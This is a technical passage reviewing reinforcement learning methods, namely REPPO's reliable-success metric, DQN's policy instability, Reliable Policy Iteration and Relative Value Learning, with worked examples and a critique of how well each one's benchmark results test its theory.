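Voelcker and colleagues also measured "reliable success", the share of runs that rise above a threshold and never fall below it again. A hypothetical example has three runs, each tested four times, with a threshold of 0.9.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Reliable success |
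|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Run B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.93 | No |
| Run C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | No |

Reporting the best policy seen in training, as Mnih and colleagues did for DQN, would put run B first.

By the end of training, about 80% of REPPO's runs met this standard at a threshold of 0.9, and PPO's share was roughly 40 percentage points lower. Some of the other PPO runs may never have reached the threshold, like run C, rather than reaching it and falling back. This is likely on tasks such as humanoid running, where PPO struggles. Scores on the control tasks are also fractions of the best result by any algorithm, so if REPPO set that record, PPO had to come within 10% of REPPO's best to count. Separate figures for runs that never reached the threshold and runs that fell back below it would show how much of the gap is due to instability.

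### How DQN can lose a good policy

DQN can also lose a good policy, even when it can represent the correct Q-values exactly. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (2022), later retitled *Does DQN Learn?*, Gopalan and Thoppe trained a variant of DQN on a problem with two states and two actions. The variant had a replay buffer and a target network, but used a linear function with two parameters instead of a neural network. All three runs started from the same parameters, with a policy close to the best one. One run settled on a worse policy, another kept switching between two suboptimal policies, and the third found the optimal policy.

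The cause is that the policy determines the data. While one policy looks best, its data move the parameters toward a particular point. If it still looks best at that point, the agent can get stuck there, however bad the policy is. If instead policy X's data move the parameters into the region where policy Y looks best, and Y's data move them back, the parameters settle on the boundary between the two regions while the policy keeps switching. Collecting more data doesn't help in either case.

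Gopalan and Thoppe's mathematical analysis covers linear functions without a replay buffer or target network, so it doesn't show how often a deep network behaves this way. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) proves that DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration converges to the optimal Q-function under certain assumptions, including one about the initial policy. The two results are compatible because the proof doesn't rule out failures where those assumptions don't hold.

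### Reliable Policy Iteration

Thoppe and Gopalan later worked on a remedy with colleagues in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar et al., 2025). They started from policy iteration, a classic method that estimates the current policy's Q-function and then switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The switch never makes the policy worse when the values are exact and stored in a table, but it can when they are approximate.

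Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI), changes how the estimates are chosen. Let $f_k$ be the previous estimate and $T_\mu f$ the expected next reward plus the discounted estimate $f$ of what follows under the current policy $\mu$. RPI picks the $f$ that is furthest from $f_k$ among those that satisfy

$$T_\mu f \ge f \ge f_k.$$

Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and $\gamma = 0.9$, so its true value is 10. The left-hand condition is $1 + 0.9f \ge f$, which holds only if $f$ is at most 10, and RPI picks 10. Now suppose the function must assign the same value to this state and a second one, which gives a reward of 2 at every step forever and has a true value of 20. A least-squares fit gives 15, which is too high for the first state, while RPI's estimate remains 10.

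Eshwar and colleagues proved that RPI's estimates never fall and never exceed the true value of the current policy. The policy can still get worse, but its value can't drop below the estimate. RPI can also stop at a suboptimal policy, so it only partly solves the problem that Gopalan and Thoppe found. A more cautious version, CRPI, mixes each new policy with the old one and has a guarantee on the improvement at each step.

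The guarantees apply when the program knows the environment's rules. For deep learning, the conditions become penalties in a loss function:

$$L = \text{average of}\ \left[-cf + \lambda_1\max(f-y,0) + \lambda_2\max(q_{\min}-f,0)\right].$$

The first term pushes each estimate up, the second pushes it down once it exceeds a DQN-style target $y$, and the third keeps it above a fixed minimum. Because the minimum is fixed, the estimates can still fall between updates.

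This loss may also produce wrong value estimates when rewards are random. Suppose the last action of an episode earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0.5. If $c$ is less than half of $\lambda_1$ and the minimum is no higher than 0, the loss is lowest at an estimate of 0. The agent would then prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.4 to this action.

*Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested the deep version of RPI on two small tasks without random rewards. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. RPI and all the baselines were run with ten seeds and six network sizes, using settings tuned on the standard tasks. The table gives the average discounted return over the last tenth of training, out of a possible 99.3.

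| Units in each of two layers | DQN | Double DQN | PPO | RPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.4 | 21.6 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
| 32 | 52.3 | 57.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| 256 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 |

RPI clearly beat DQN and roughly matched PPO. DQN did even worse than the table suggests, because discounting gives the later steps little weight. If every episode had the same length, a return of 75 would mean the pole fell after about 138 steps. Such a poor result on one of the simplest standard tasks may mean the DQN baseline was weak.

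On Inverted Pendulum, a similar task with continuous actions, PPO's final return ranged from 59 to 88 across the network sizes, while RPI's ranged from 95 to 100. TD3 scored 100 with every size but learned more slowly than RPI. The general pattern held when Eshwar and colleagues halved or doubled gravity, the mass of the cart or the mass of the pole.

### Relative Value Learning and 30 games out of 49

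In Relative Value Learning, Höftmann and colleagues trained PPO's critic to predict the difference in value between two states, $\Delta(s_i,s_j) = V(s_i) - V(s_j)$, because only these differences affect the choice of action. They proved that repeated Bellman updates on exact differences converge to the true differences.

To compute advantages, the method first sets the value of each trajectory's starting state to 0 and measures the other states relative to it. If the starting state's true value is $C$, this raises each one-step error by $(1-\gamma)C$. With $C = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, it adds almost 17 to the early advantages in a long trajectory. This doesn't change the average policy gradient, but it can make the gradient noisier. Höftmann and colleagues reduce the extra amount by using the predicted differences to rank the starting states in a batch and giving each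 a suitable offset.

The method changes how the critic learns but leaves the network almost unchanged. The network's last layer is linear, so $\Delta(s_i,s_j)$ is the output for one state minus the output for the other, as with an ordinary critic.

Höftmann and colleagues trained this version of PPO on 49 Atari games for 40 million frames, with ten seeds each. It beat PPO in 30 games, and they describe the result as competitive. If each game were a coin toss between the two algorithms, one or the other would win at least 30 games about 15% of the time.

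As in PPO's 2017 comparison with ACER, the win count does not show the margins. Relative Value Learning won Boxing by 94.8 to 94.6 and Video Pinball by 138,565 to 37,389, and lost Centipede by 1,226 to 4,386. In at least 17 of its 30 wins, the margin was smaller than the larger of the two algorithms' standard deviations. Excluding wins and losses this close leaves at least 12 wins and 9 losses.

The PPO scores are the ones Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, from three seeds. Newer PPO implementations score higher in some games. In Chopper Command, Relative Value Learning scored 4,435, compared with 3,516 for PPO in 2017, but two of the PPO implementations that Hundal and colleagues tested scored over 5,500 after the same number of frames. Relative Value Learning also made 40 training updates per round, while PPO made 12 in 2017 with the same amount of data per round.

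### Which theories the comparisons test

PQN's higher score than PPO is weak evidence for the stability analysis, because the two algorithms differ in much more than normalisation. Gallici and colleagues' experiments with individual components are more informative. Removing LayerNorm clearly lowered PQN's Atari score, as the theory predicts. Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions left the final score unchanged and made training about six times slower. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 also lowered the score substantially, so part of PQN's success comes from multi-step targets, which the stability theorem doesn't address.

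PQN's main experiments also left out the penalty that the theorem requires. Gallici and colleagues needed it only for Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy learning diverge, and even there LayerNorm provided most of the stability. On the open-ended game Craftax, PQN with memory scored 16% and PPO with memory scored 15.3%. The listed PQN settings for Craftax use batch normalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

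REPPO has the most direct test of its central idea. When Voelcker and colleagues put PPO's clipped objective back into REPPO and kept the rest, it did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. This suggests that the other changes can't explain REPPO's lead by themselves, although the clipped objective's noisier gradient may have upset the automatic tuning of the KL limit. A version with a score-based gradient and the learned Q-function did much better than the clipped version, so some of the gain comes from having a Q-function and avoiding probability ratios, whichever gradient the algorithm uses. Removing the KL limit made REPPO worse than PPO, so a less noisy gradient isn't enough on its own.

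The critic's estimates test RPI better than its scores do. RPI's estimates stayed below the true returns with every network size, as they should in theory when the environment's rules are known, while DQN's often exceeded the highest possible return. But TD3's estimates also stayed below the true returns on Inverted Pendulum, even though TD3 doesn't use RPI's loss. The experiments therefore support the claim that RPI's estimates are a lower bound on the true returns, but they don't show that this bound caused the better policies.

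The Atari scores hardly test the theory behind Relative Value Learning, which implies that the relative critic should give the same average gradient as an accurate ordinary critic. A win over PPO could come from the additional updates, the newer code or chance. Höftmann and colleagues varied the offsets and the choice of state pairs, but they used the relative critic in every version they trained. Running an ordinary critic in the same code, with 40 updates per round and the same ten seeds, would show whether learning value differences helps.
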